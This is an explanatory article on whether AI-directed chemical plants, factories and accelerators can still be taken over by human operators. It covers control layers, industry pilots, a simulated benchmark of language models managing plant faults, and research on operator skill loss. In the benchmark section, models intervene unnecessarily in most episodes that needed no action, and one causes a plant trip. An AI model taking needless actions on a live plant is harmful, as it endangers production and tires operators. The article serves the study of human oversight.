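# Can AI-run industrial plants and launch sites also be built for human operators?

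## What does it mean for a facility to run itself and still serve its operators?

An AI-directed facility is a plant, factory or launch site where an AI system makes the routine operating decisions. It still has operators, the people responsible for running it from a control room or on site. In an ordinary chemical plant, the operators decide how hard to run the plant, work out what to do when a pump fails, and restart the plant after a shutdown. In an AI-directed plant, software does some or all of this, while the operators watch it or do something else until an alarm sounds.

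Operators in the chemical, petrochemical and oil refining industries already work mostly as supervisors, issuing commands under written operating rules and leaving direct control to automatic equipment (*Bio-inspired metaheuristic optimization for hierarchical architecture design of industrial control systems*, 2026). An AI that runs a plant therefore takes over a supervisor's job. The practical problem is whether people can still do that job when they want it back or when the AI fails while running the plant.

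### One heated reactor, layer by layer

The plant modelled in *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) is a convenient example. Isopropanol flows into a tank at about 63 °C and 3 bar, where it breaks down into acetone and hydrogen. The reaction absorbs heat, so a jacket around the tank has to keep heating it. The hydrogen leaves through a valve, and the liquid goes on to a column that separates the acetone. The plant is simulated, and its designers altered the chemistry to make the reaction work in a liquid, but its controls are arranged in the usual way.

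At the bottom is regulatory control: fast, conventional feedback loops, each of which holds one measured quantity at its setpoint (the value that the loop has orders to hold). The temperature loop reads a thermometer, subtracts the reading from the setpoint to get an error *e*, and adjusts the heating *u*. The model plant has eight loops of the common proportional-integral kind, which follow a rule of this form:

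$$u(t) = u_0 + K\left(e(t) + \frac{1}{T}\int_0^t e(s)\,ds\right)$$

The constants *K* and *T* set how hard and how fast the loop reacts. The first term in the bracket responds to the current error. The integral keeps growing while any error remains, which stops the temperature from settling a degree short of its target. The loop has no information beyond its one reading, so if the pressure sensor reads low, the pressure loop will hold the vent too far closed, and the true pressure will climb while the displayed pressure looks correct.

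In many plants, an optimising layer chooses the setpoints in two steps that run at different speeds, as *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes. Every few hours or days, a program called real-time optimisation works out the most profitable operating point. A model predictive controller then steers the plant to that point. It uses a model of the process to plan a series of moves, makes only the first, then takes new measurements and plans again. The regulatory loops below carry out each move within seconds. This arrangement works well as long as the model resembles the plant.

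The safety instrumented system is separate from these layers. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, and it brings the plant to a safe state when a limit is passed, whatever the normal controls are doing. Its separate sensors protect against the faulty pressure reading described above. In the model plant, the system has 11 protective functions and can use an emergency cooling circuit and a blowdown valve that work independently of the normal controls. Engineers call an automatic protective shutdown a trip.

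The loops are built for roughly normal conditions, and the trip ends production. An abnormal situation falls between the two. The plant has left the conditions for which engineers designed the normal controls, but it has not yet had an accident. Someone has to start the spare when a feed pump fails, or cut the throughput when a heat exchanger slowly loses capacity. Neither the loops nor the safety system will do this, so 22 alarms alert the operators, who have to find the cause, weigh the options and act before the trip stops production. When Vyas and Mercangöz ran 20 fault scenarios with nobody intervening, 18 ended in a plant stop.

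A second simulation shows the same gap. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026), Khalid Alhazmi of the Saudi chemical company SABIC used the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test plant for control research. With only the regulatory loops controlling it, the plant tripped in 15 of 39 runs. Neither simulation measures how often real plants get into trouble, because Alhazmi set the severity of the disturbances so that the loops would fail, and Vyas and Mercangöz tested only faults. But both show that a plant with sound loops and a sound safety system still needs someone or something to supervise it.

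Engineers place a supervisory AI in this gap, a system that sets targets and modes for the ordinary control loops without moving valves or motors directly. Alhazmi's version can only change a setpoint within checked limits, switch on a protective component that engineers prepared beforehand, carry out a procedure that people have audited, begin an orderly shutdown, or do nothing. Its interface has no command for moving a valve. Vyas and Mercangöz likewise placed their AI agents above the basic controls and gave them no way to bypass the protective logic.

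There are good reasons to keep the AI at the supervisory level. Alhazmi points out that a language model in a fast loop comes with no proof of stability and no guaranteed response time. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) reports a case in which a language model with direct control failed to regulate the process at all. Supervisory tuning of the loops improved the plant's normal response, but the adjustments became irregular when a measurement drifted.

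The arrangement also happens to suit people. An AI that works through setpoints and prepared procedures uses the same handles as a human supervisor, so switching it off leaves the loops running and the handles where they were. (Whether a given crew can then use them well is a separate matter, and a harder one.)

### Levels of automation, and why one number is not enough

The best-known scale for describing how much a machine does comes from research on remotely controlled undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) proposed ten levels. In the version later writers usually reprint, the person does everything at level 1. At level 2 the computer offers options, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives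 the person a limited time to veto. From level 7 upward it acts by itself. It always reports afterwards at level 7, only when asked at level 8, and only when its program calls for a report at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person altogether.

The computer does the same amount of work at levels 7, 8 and 9 of this scale, which differ only in how much the person learns about it. So the scale combines automation and reporting, which a designer can choose separately. A plant could automate every routine decision and still report every one of them.

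Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, took the single ladder apart. They distinguished four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each can be more or less automatic, independently of the others. A conventional plant like the model reactor might divide its work in this way:

| Job | Gathering information | Analysing | Deciding | Acting |
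|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the temperature | automatic | automatic | automatic | automatic |
| Choose tomorrow's production rate | automatic | automatic | software proposes, operator approves | automatic |
| Respond to a failed pump | automatic alarm | operator | operator | operator, from the control room |
| Repair the pump | mostly people | people | people | people |

Adding a supervisory AI changes the third row, and perhaps the second, but not the fourth, and no single number describes that plant either before or after the change.

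People still want a single number for how automated a facility is. In *Status of Accelerator Automation in the Community*, Reimann, Miyahara and colleagues (2026) proposed a scale from 0 to 5 for particle accelerators, modeled on the one for self-driving cars, and surveyed laboratories around the world. Of 29 responses, only the one for the Large Hadron Collider reported level 4, and none reported level 5. For a few machines, two people had answered independently, and their ratings differed by one level in four of six comparisons. The sample is tiny, but one would expect such disagreement if a machine runs its own start-up sequence and still needs a person to tune the beam. Even at level 5, "full automation", people still do the physical repairs, and when something breaks, the machine is supposed to reach a safe state and alert the right expert.

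A facility can be both "fully automated" and "human-operated", because the first term describes who does the work on an ordinary day and the second, at least in the sense that matters for design, describes what people can do if they choose to or have to. A plant can run for months without anyone touching it and still have a working control room. Having people at every console also doesn't guarantee that they could stop the plant in time.

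### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes the person's part in each decision. A person in the loop must approve each action before the system takes it. A person on the loop watches and can intervene. When people are out of the loop, no one takes part while the system runs.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, apply these terms to critical infrastructure. They consider the distinction between "in" and "on" crucial, because a system with a person in the loop waits for approval, while one with a person on the loop acts unless that person objects. They would leave millisecond balancing of a power grid to machines alone, since nobody can react that fast. They would have a person supervise steady operation and require explicit approval to restore service after a failure. They add a fourth role, "in command", for the people who set the goals and limits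 within which everything else operates. They base this allocation on standards and crisis research, not experiments, but their main point, that one facility can use several modes at once for different functions, also applies to the reactor. A trip happens with nobody in the loop, routine setpoint changes can go ahead with an operator on the loop, and a restart after a trip can require signed approval.

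Putting operators on the loop gives them the kind of job that the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described, with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do", even though the arrangement can look like a comfortable compromise.

### When stopping is safe, and when it is not

A facility's fallback is the state or way of running it enters when its AI fails or someone switches the AI off. A driverless metro's fallback is to stop the train, which Alhazmi argues is why regulators could certify trains with no staff aboard. Self-driving cars and the fully automated accelerator that Reimann and colleagues envision follow the same pattern.

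A chemical plant can also be stopped, by tripping it. But a trip interrupts production and puts the plant through a shutdown and then a start-up, the phases in which, as Alhazmi notes, process-safety incidents concentrate. Tripping is still right once a reactor passes a hard limit. Stopping resolves less in a plant than on a metro, though the difference is one of degree. A stopped train mostly gives people time to respond, and passengers stuck in a tunnel still need help, but a stopped reactor remains full of warm liquid and hydrogen and has to be restarted.

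So a plant needs a fallback between the AI and the trip. *Development and Experimental Evaluation of Grey-Box Models* (2019) describes a small energy plant designed with a rule-based controller that can run it by conventional methods if the optimising layer above fails. At the heated reactor, the equivalent would be for the loops to keep holding their last setpoints while the operators take over the supervisory decisions, with the trip still available if they make a mistake. Production would probably be less efficient, and it would continue only as long as the operators could handle whatever happened next. A chemical plant's fallback therefore depends on people in a way that a metro's does not.

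A rocket in flight is an even harder case because it cannot stop or wait for someone to take over. The fallback is to end the flight, and some rockets now carry equipment that makes that decision on board.

### Four abilities

A facility that runs itself can still serve its operators if people can see its state, stop it, control part of it, and run it without the AI for a stated time. This is a working test for comparing facilities as different as a refinery and a launch range, not one issued by a regulator or standards body.

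The working test is similar to two others. Sharma and Pursiainen would accept high autonomy in critical infrastructure only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take back control in time. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, define meaningful human control as the combination of understanding, intervention and traceable responsibility. The working test leaves out responsibility because it depends more on contracts and law than on control room design. It adds duration, which neither of the others mentions.

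Operators need more than screens to follow the state of a facility. The US Federal Aviation Administration warns in the *Automation* chapter of its design standard that users cannot stay aware of a system by watching passively and need to be actively involved. An operator at the heated reactor should be able to tell what the temperature is, what the AI is trying to do about it, and how long remains before a trip.

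An operator can stop the process, or stop the AI and leave the process running. People easily confuse the two. Both are forms of manual override, in which a person stops, replaces or reverses an automatic action with immediate effect. On a metro they have nearly the same result, but at the reactor the results are very different, and an operator who wants to stop the AI but has only a button that stops the process will hesitate to press it.

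Steering part of a facility means taking over one loop or unit, such as the distillation column, while the AI runs the rest. Researchers on remote manipulators call this sharing control, and they call it trading control when one side hands the whole task to the other. Sharing is awkward in a plant because the parts interact. The reactor's outflow is the column's feed, so an operator who holds one unit steady by hand also affects the conditions under which the AI adjusts the other.

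An owner who promises the last ability, running without the AI, should be able to say for how many hours, at what production rate and with how many operators. A crew can easily hold the reactor steady for an hour while a server restarts. Running it for a month takes enough trained people to fill every shift, and they will have to deal with pump failures, changes of product and at least one night when two things go wrong together.

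## How far can AI run a plant without people?

The boldest claim from a working plant concerns Borouge's plant at Ruwais in Abu Dhabi, which makes polyethylene and polypropylene. Borouge and the automation company Honeywell ran trials there in 2025, and in January 2026 Borouge announced a successful proof of concept for autonomous operation. According to *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026), the results "indicate the potential" to increase efficiency by up to 20%, reduce downtime by 20% and lower operating costs by up to 15%.

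These are Borouge's estimates of what it might gain, announced without a baseline, a definition of efficiency or the number of hours the AI ran. Retellings also tend to drop the word "potential". Energy Connects' *Borouge completes AI proof of concept in Ruwais*, for example, describes the trials as "indicating a rise in efficiency by up to 20%". The company has been more careful. WAM's *Borouge International accelerates AI, digitalisation deployment* (2026), a November report from the Emirati state news agency, still presents the same percentages as potential gains. It also describes the project as "progress toward" an AI-driven control room, so presumably Ruwais doesn't have one yet.

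Descriptions of what the AI does there grew stronger over the year. In June, Honeywell (2026) launched the product, Experion Cognition, and described it as a control platform that makes recommendations and automated decisions. Indian Chemical News' *Honeywell pushes industrial automation toward “autonomous control rooms” with Borouge Pilot* (2026) described an AI that can recommend corrective actions and in some cases carry them out. By August, Ford (2026) wrote in the Honeywell article *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority* that an agent at Ruwais had identified and corrected abnormal situations by itself "with minimal operator oversight".

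If that is accurate, the AI did the job that the loops and the trip leave to people. But Ford doesn't say how many abnormal situations the agent met, what they were, or how many it misjudged. Honeywell's launch statement doesn't include a list of the setpoints or valves the AI may move, or an explanation of how an operator stops it. Ford argues that organisations need explicit rules for what an AI may recommend, what it may execute and when people take precedence. This is good advice, but it would be more useful if he had included the rules for Ruwais.

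An outsider also can't check the claim against Borouge's output, because recent changes in output were large enough to hide almost any effect of an AI in one control room. WAM's *Borouge reports 22% increase in Q3 sales volumes* (2026) states that the company's plants ran at 60% of capacity in the second quarter, 76% in the third and 90% in October. Output rose as the supply of ethane recovered from regional disruption.

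Honeywell also reports that in several pilots the platform predicted alarm incidents 5 to 10 minutes ahead on average. Ford names TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery as a site where it gave up to 10 minutes' warning. Ten minutes is a long time in a control room, but the warning's value depends on how many predicted incidents never happen, and neither Honeywell nor Ford gives that figure.

Honeywell has been more cautious about buildings. In October 2026 it launched Forge Cognition, which puts AI agents on top of the systems that heat, cool and secure a building. The platform has manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, but chief technology officer Suresh Venkatarayalu said the company had not opened the autonomous one (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell*). He expected people to stay in the loop for probably two to three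 years, after which customers would decide.

The test site was Voyager, Nvidia's headquarters building, which has about 900 pieces of equipment. Venkatarayalu said that 90% to 95% of the alarms in its security and access system had been false, and that eight or nine people per shift had been clearing them. The AI now sorts the alarms, and operators can open each one and mark whether they agree with the AI. Honeywell claims up to 90% fewer unnecessary alerts from the building management system. Honeywell also found potential energy savings of close to 10%, but Lichtenberg notes that nobody has achieved them yet.

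One company reported closed-loop AI in a petrochemical plant but held it back from a heating system. The most likely explanation is that the vendor's engineers watch a pilot at one site, while a product has to work in buildings they have never visited.

### Two valves in Yokkaichi

The AI control system with the longest record in a working plant has a much narrower job. At a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, the rubber maker ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene in a distillation column. Until 2022, operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level in the column steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional control had not managed to balance those two goals.

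ENEOS and the Japanese automation company Yokogawa put the two valves under the control of a reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. The program trained on a simulator that the engineers had built from plant data. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS says in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* that engineers then examined the program's behaviour and sent it back for more training if they couldn't explain its moves or see an energy benefit. Before it was given control of the valves, he says, the program then spent six months only making recommendations. Operators reviewed them and typed the ones they accepted into the control system.

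The AI trial ran for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. It resumed after a maintenance shutdown and lasted about a year, through outside temperature changes of about 40 °C. In March 2023, Yokogawa and ENEOS announced that the plant would adopt the AI permanently and reported 40% less steam use than under manual control (Yokogawa, 2023). Sakura reports that the AI has now run for more than four years without model-related problems.

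Rule-based limits restrict how the AI can move the valves, and the plant's alarms and interlocks remain active. Operators can switch the AI off and return to conventional operation. Because it moves valves directly, the AI is not strictly supervisory, but it works on a slow process in one part of a plant that was already highly automated.

The evidence comes from the two companies, and Yokogawa sponsored the *Control Global* coverage. The steam saving is measured against people adjusting valves by hand, so it doesn't show how a newly designed conventional controller would have done. The four years of routine production are more persuasive, because they would be hard to fake and a plant that sells its product has reason to drop a controller that spoils it.

 

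An operator who switches this AI off has to go back to adjusting two valves every 15 minutes. The crew of 2022 had done that for years, but someone who joined in 2023 may never have done it for a whole shift.

Yokogawa has since used AI to control larger units. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several of its AI agents control the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas with a solvent called an amine. The rollout again began in a simulator and proceeded one subsection at a time, with the plant's interlocks left intact. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* reports preliminary results of 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power and far fewer manual interventions. These savings are well below 40%, as one would expect where the earlier control was better than hand adjustment, though the two units are too different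 for a proper comparison. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (November 2026) announces a new release of its plant control system with AI functions built in as standard. An AI controller is thus becoming something a plant can buy with its control system, whereas ENEOS needed a special project.

Google took a similar path with data-centre cooling. In 2016 its subsidiary DeepMind reported that an AI recommending cooling settings had cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. Two years later Google let the AI control the cooling directly. Every five minutes the AI read thousands of sensors, chose the settings that it predicted would use the least energy within safety constraints, and sent them to the local control system, which checked them again before acting. Operators could return the cooling to ordinary rule-based control at any time. By Google's own measurements, the system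 saved about 30%. In later trials at two sites outside Google's data centres, DeepMind reported savings of about 9% and 13%.

Data-centre cooling has a better fallback than a chemical plant does, because the ordinary control rules can run the cooling indefinitely without anyone having to work out what to do next.

### Factories and accelerators

In factories, AI has so far done more to prepare decisions than to make them. Леви, in *Окончательное решение остается за человеком* ("The final decision stays with a person"), a column for the Russian newspaper Kommersant, describes tools that Siemens and Nvidia have shown at a working electronics plant in Erlangen, Germany. When an order arrives, an AI planner proposes ways to fill it. Software tests each plan on a digital copy of the factory to see how it would affect the workload and the other orders, and a person then chooses one.

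The same factory uses AI to prepare quality inspection for circuit boards that don't exist yet. The AI generates thousands of realistic images from a board's digital design, some with defects, and engineers use them to train the system that will inspect the real boards. Siemens claims this cuts engineering work by up to 85% and time to market by up to 40%. The second figure covers only the preparation of new products, not production speed. At BMW's plant in Debrecen, Hungary, specialists used a digital copy of the plant to check the layout, robots and logistics before production started. People at these sites still design the line, judge the plans and take responsibility for the decisions. A fully autonomous factory remains a goal for Siemens and Nvidia.

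Reimann and colleagues surveyed accelerators at an operators' workshop in September 2025 and found about a third of the machines at level 1, where software helps but a person still does the tuning. At level 2, operators start routines that carry out a sequence or search for better settings. A level 3 machine keeps itself stable and needs an operator only when the goals or conditions change. The Large Hadron Collider, at level 4, also performs its own setup and recommissioning, which operators start and supervise.

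Respondents expected quick progress, but none expected to reach level 5 within about ten years. They expected nearly 60% of the machines to be at level 3 or above once laboratories finish their planned upgrades, and nearly 60% to be at level 4 in about ten years. About one in ten expected to have no true automation even then. The respondents run the machines, so their forecasts are informed, but they were attending a workshop on running them and may be more optimistic about upgrades than their budgets justify.

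When asked what would drive the next step, 62% of respondents named automatic tuning algorithms and 45% named sequencers, which are programs that take a machine through fixed steps in order. Hardly any named language models. A facility can move far up an automation scale using methods that few people would now call AI.

### A language model handles the abnormal cases

No one has published a count of AI's successes and failures in the live cases, so it is still unclear how an AI behaves when a plant malfunctions. Alhazmi published such a count for a simulated plant in August 2026.

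The Tennessee Eastman process consists of a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a recycle compressor and a stripper, which removes leftover reactants from the product. It has 41 measurements and 12 valves or other actuators, and it is unstable without control. It shuts down automatically if the reactor reaches a pressure of 3,000 kPa or a temperature of 175 °C, or if any of three vessels becomes too full or too empty.

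The conventional controls come in two versions. The reference controller reproduces a complete strategy that the control engineer N. L. Ricker published in 1996. The baseline uses the same strategy but switches off the composition trims, which correct the mix of reactants, and the override loops, which cut production as the plant approaches a limit. The AI worked on top of the baseline and could, among other things, switch these components back on.

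The AI was a general-purpose reasoning model, a language model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. It had no training for this plant. Software called it when a new alarm sounded, at most once every 15 minutes, and also ran a check every two hours. The software could call it at most 12 times in each 48-hour episode. Any action took effect three minutes after the call.

At each call the model received a summary of the plant's state in place of the raw readings. For each hard limit, the summary gave the remaining margin and the time left at the current trend:

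$$t_{\text{limit}} = \frac{L - y}{b}$$

Here *L* is the limit, *y* the current reading and *b* the rate of change. If a reactor is at 2,900 kPa and its pressure rises by 20 kPa an hour, it will reach a limit of 3,000 kPa in five hours. If the trend pointed away from the limit, or was smaller than its standard error, the summary listed the quantity as stable. It also listed the active alarms, valves that had reached the end of their travel, conflicting instrument readings, the effects of the model's earlier actions, and a forecast of what would happen if nobody acted.

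The model replied with one diagnosis from a list of 12, such as a stuck valve or a loss of feed, and one action from its restricted list. It could do nothing, order a shutdown, change one of nine setpoints, use a trim or an override (overrides stayed on once activated), or start one of four prepared procedures. These procedures cut production in stages by 25%, cut it in stages by 50%, released pressure, or lowered production to the lowest stable rate.

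A separate program, the validator, then checked that the action was within range, small enough, long enough after the previous one, and within the budget for the episode. For setpoint changes and for switching on components, it also simulated the next six hours twice, once with the action and once without. It rejected any action that would cause a trip that wouldn't happen otherwise, bring a trip forward by more than six minutes, or push a pressure or temperature margin further below its floor than doing nothing would. If the validator rejected an action, the model got the reasons and one chance to revise it.

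This simulation used a model of the normal plant and a guess at the disturbance, because nobody in a real control room would know the true disturbance.

Alhazmi ran 13 scenarios with three noise seeds each. A seed fixes the random measurement error, so every controller faces identical conditions. In five scenarios, the baseline was adequate and the right response was to leave it alone. In another five, the safety-critical ones, a disturbance led to a trip under the baseline. The remaining three required a change of product grade that the baseline couldn't follow. An episode succeeded if the plant stayed within every hard limit for 48 hours, so an orderly shutdown counted as a failure.

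| Controller | Within limits, of 39 | Trips | Named the right cause at least once | Model cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24 | 15 | – | – |
| Reference controller | 39 | 0 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high effort (main model) | 39 | 0 | 85% | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low effort | 38 | 1 | 82% | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 2 | 77% | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 0 | 74% | $0.07 |

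In one of the safety-critical episodes, the mix of reactants shifted and a pressure alarm sounded after 2.9 hours. The main model identified the problem and switched on the composition trims, then cut production and lowered the reactor level. The plant ran for the full 48 hours, whereas under the baseline it tripped at about six.

### What the reasoning added

The margin over the baseline, 39 to 24, is weak evidence of how good the model is. Alhazmi made the safety-critical disturbances severe enough to trip the baseline and checked beforehand that the reference controller could survive them. The disturbances therefore had a known remedy, which was among the model's permitted actions. A plant that already has good advanced control would have gained nothing on this measure.

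The statistics need the same care. The model saved 15 episodes that the baseline lost and lost none that it saved, which in an exact McNemar test (a test for paired outcomes) gives

$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{15} \approx 0.00006$$

But those 15 episodes are five scenarios, each run three times with different measurement noise. Counting scenarios instead of episodes gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06. The 95% confidence interval for the comparison with the reference controller extends nine percentage points either way, so there could be a modest difference despite the tie at 39.

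A fixed rule table using the same summary, actions and validator matched the model's record of staying within limits, so keeping the plant running on this benchmark didn't require a reasoning model. The table's rules were generic, such as cutting production at critical pressure and switching on the protective components if alarms persist.

The model did much better at finding the cause. It named the right one in all 15 safety-critical episodes, while the rule table did so in two. That could matter a great deal, because an operator who takes over and the crew sent to fix the fault both need to know what is wrong. But the score is generous, because an episode counted as correct if the model named the right cause at any call, and its final diagnoses were less accurate. The rule table was also a weak baseline, since it reacts to alarm thresholds and does no real diagnosis. A fairer test would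 compare the model with dedicated fault-diagnosis software.

The model also gave up production for safety. In the safety-critical episodes, it ran the reactant feed about 19% below the reference controller's rate. This reduced average peak pressure from 2,797 kPa to 2,774 kPa, adding 23 kPa of margin below the 3,000 kPa limit. An owner might accept the lost production for a few hours in an emergency, but probably not as the normal way to run the plant. Alhazmi attributes the reduced feed to instructions that rank safety above economics and suggests adding an instruction to restore production once the danger has passed.

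The model's performance depended as much on the information it received as on its reasoning. When asked to lower the product grade with no other disturbance present, it did nothing in all three runs, and the product settled 13.6 percentage points from its target. The summary had listed the target and the measurement side by side without stating the gap, a problem operators will recognise from their own screens. Once the summary stated the gap, the model corrected the grade in all nine product-change episodes. Alhazmi tested the fix on the same scenarios that had exposed the fault, so it's unclear how many similar omissions remain.

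All four configurations intervened when the plant needed no action, doing so in 42 of 60 such episodes (70%) overall. In 41 of those 42, the plant kept running despite the changes. In the other, GLM-5.2 mistook a disturbance that would have corrected itself for a compound fault. It switched on the overrides, cut production and moved setpoints until the stripper ran too low and the plant tripped. Without the AI, the plant would have kept running. Such frequent unnecessary interventions would also tire an operator, who would have to decide each time whether the change meant anything.

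The other two of the three trips in 156 episodes came from wrong diagnoses. In one, Sonnet-5 at low effort blamed a sticking valve when the real cause was a reactant imbalance. At high effort, with the same scenario and noise, it found the real cause and kept the plant running, but one pair of runs isn't enough to show that more reasoning generally helps. In the other, GLM-5.2 diagnosed the problem correctly, then switched to a wrong diagnosis and corrected for a loss of feed that had not occurred.

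The validator prevented none of these trips, because each action was acceptable on its own and only the sequence caused the trip. When Alhazmi removed the validator from the main model, the plant still stayed within limits in all 39 episodes. Alhazmi takes this as evidence that the model made the good decisions itself, which seems right. It also means that the validator's value is still unproven. In the main model's runs, its forward simulation rejected nothing, and its simpler checks rejected only three proposals, all at or barely beyond a limit. The short list of permitted actions constrained the model throughout, even when the validator was removed.

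The test left out several hard cases. No sensor or actuator failed, so the model never had to detect a false pressure reading. Every safety-critical scenario had a prepared remedy, but the worst emergencies in a real plant may not have one. The model's answers also vary from run to run, and Alhazmi did not repeat the runs to measure how much. The code and scenarios are public, so other researchers can measure this.

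Honeywell reports that an AI corrected abnormal situations in a real plant at Ruwais, but doesn't say how many. Alhazmi gives all the counts, but for a simulated plant. Neither compares the AI with a trained crew facing the same faults. Alhazmi expects an operator's familiarity with a particular plant to be most valuable when the plant stops behaving like its model. The AI's forecasts are also least reliable then.

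## Why is it hard for people to take over, and what helps?

Operators get to know a plant by running it, and they do much less of that when an AI directs the plant. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined the effects of this lost practice in process plants and cockpits where a computer handled normal operation and a person had to take over when something went wrong. Much of the later research on the subject builds on that paper.

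Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) argues that designers consider operators unreliable, so they automate as much of the operators' work as they can. Designers can automate only the tasks they can specify, which leaves the rest to the operators. In practice, operators watch the automation, which is dull, and deal with its failures, which are rare and difficult.

Automation also takes away the practice operators need for taking over. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in one direction and then the other. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may overshoot like a beginner and set the plant swinging. It is then hard to tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from the corrections. Taking over also requires more skill than normal running,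 because something is usually already wrong.

Operators' knowledge of the plant also fades when they rarely use it, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace working on the process and seeing the results. She also noticed that the automated plants of her time relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, experience that the next generation would lack.

Even an operator with fresh skills and good knowledge needs to know what the plant is doing, and the current readings aren't enough for that. Someone who has been running a process for an hour also remembers what they expected it to do, what they tried, and what they planned to do next. Bainbridge reports that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel for the process. An operator who takes over when an alarm sounds has to start without it.

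Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display on which very little happens, so operators can't keep up with the plant just by watching it. The plant therefore needs an alarm system, and somebody has to notice when that system fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If the owner installed the computer because it decides faster and takes more into account than operators can, they can't check each decision either. At best they can judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

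Good automation can also hide a developing fault. Suppose the heating jacket on the reactor from the first section slowly fouls. The temperature loop compensates by opening the heating valve a little further each day, so the temperature stays at its setpoint. The trend becomes visible only when the valve is fully open, and by then the operator has no heating left in reserve. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously and should monitor the variables they control for unusual movement.

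She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely have to do anything.

A plant's overall safety depends on how often people have to take over as well as on how well they do it, so the argument about why takeovers can go badly doesn't establish that automation makes a plant less safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crew handles 50 abnormal situations a year and fails in 2% of them, or one a year. If an AI leaves the crew only five, and lack of practice raises their failure rate to 10%, they will fail once every two years. If the rate rises to 40%, they will fail twice a year. In this example, the crew has fewer failures than before only if the rate stays below 20%. No plant has published the figures needed to make this comparison for an actual crew.

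Supervisory AI also changes some of Bainbridge's premises. The designers she wrote about left abnormal situations to people because they could not write rules for them, whereas the reasoning model in Alhazmi's simulation handled many of them. Operators would be left with the cases that the AI could not handle either, which should be rarer and harder than the ones she had in mind. But the model acted slowly enough for a person to keep up, unlike the fast computers she described.

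### What the experiments found

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995), people did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists. When the system failed, they had to make the decisions themselves. Those who understood the situation less well took longer to decide. People who had kept more control over the task lost less of their understanding. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of this loss was that people had shifted from actively working out answers to passively receiving them.

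This matters for plants because it happened within an experiment, which was too short for people's skills to fade. Skill loss is slow and an owner can address it with training, but even a fully trained operator can lose awareness in the middle of a shift.

Automating decisions does not always make people less aware of what is happening, at least in a laboratory task lasting minutes. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports a later experiment in which 30 people did a simulated control task while the computer took over different combinations of monitoring, proposing options, choosing one and carrying it out. Having the computer carry out the actions improved performance most while everything worked, but people recovered less well from a failure if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. When the computer chose among the options,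 people reported less work and had better awareness, perhaps because they had more attention to spare.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 such experiments. More automation improved routine performance and, less consistently, reduced workload, but it worsened awareness and performance when the automation failed. In the four-part scheme from the first section, the harm seemed most likely where automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. A supervisory AI that picks the setpoint is therefore probably riskier in this respect than a system that diagnoses a fault and leaves the response to the operator.

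The meta-analysis summarises its results by statistical significance, so it shows the direction of the trade-off but not its size. An owner can't use it to work out how many seconds a given gain in efficiency will add to recovery time. Individual experiments also differ, as the 1999 result on awareness shows. I still expect the pattern to hold in plants, because the mechanism doesn't depend on anything specific to a laboratory.

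In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), Abbas, Amazu and colleagues at the Politecnico di Torino and Technological University Dublin came closer to the conditions of a real control room by putting chemical engineering students in charge of a simulated formaldehyde plant. Each student worked through three faults lasting 15 to 18 minutes. In one, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and the student had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand. In the hardest, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms, and the student had to hold the reactor temperature while a colleague worked on the equipment outside.

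Both groups of students had written procedures on screen. One group also had an AI that identified the likely cause of the problem, sometimes before the alarm, and suggested an exact value to enter. The students with AI reacted sooner, recovered the plant faster, followed the correct procedure more accurately and reported a lighter workload. But the two groups' plants ended up in similar condition on average, and the students with AI scored lower on questionnaires about their awareness of the situation.

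In the alarm flood, the students with AI became less accurate and found the work harder. The correct cooling setting kept changing, so they had to keep typing in new values from the AI while alarms piled up. Abbas and colleagues suggest letting either the AI or people handle such cases alone.

This experiment's findings call for caution. Awareness rose according to the abstract but fell according to the results section. The group sizes add up to 48, although the study had 47 participants. Abbas and colleagues plot the group differences without giving effect sizes. Most importantly for takeover, the AI never failed or gave bad advice in any scenario, so the experiment shows what happens when people work with an AI and gives only indirect evidence of how they would manage after losing it.

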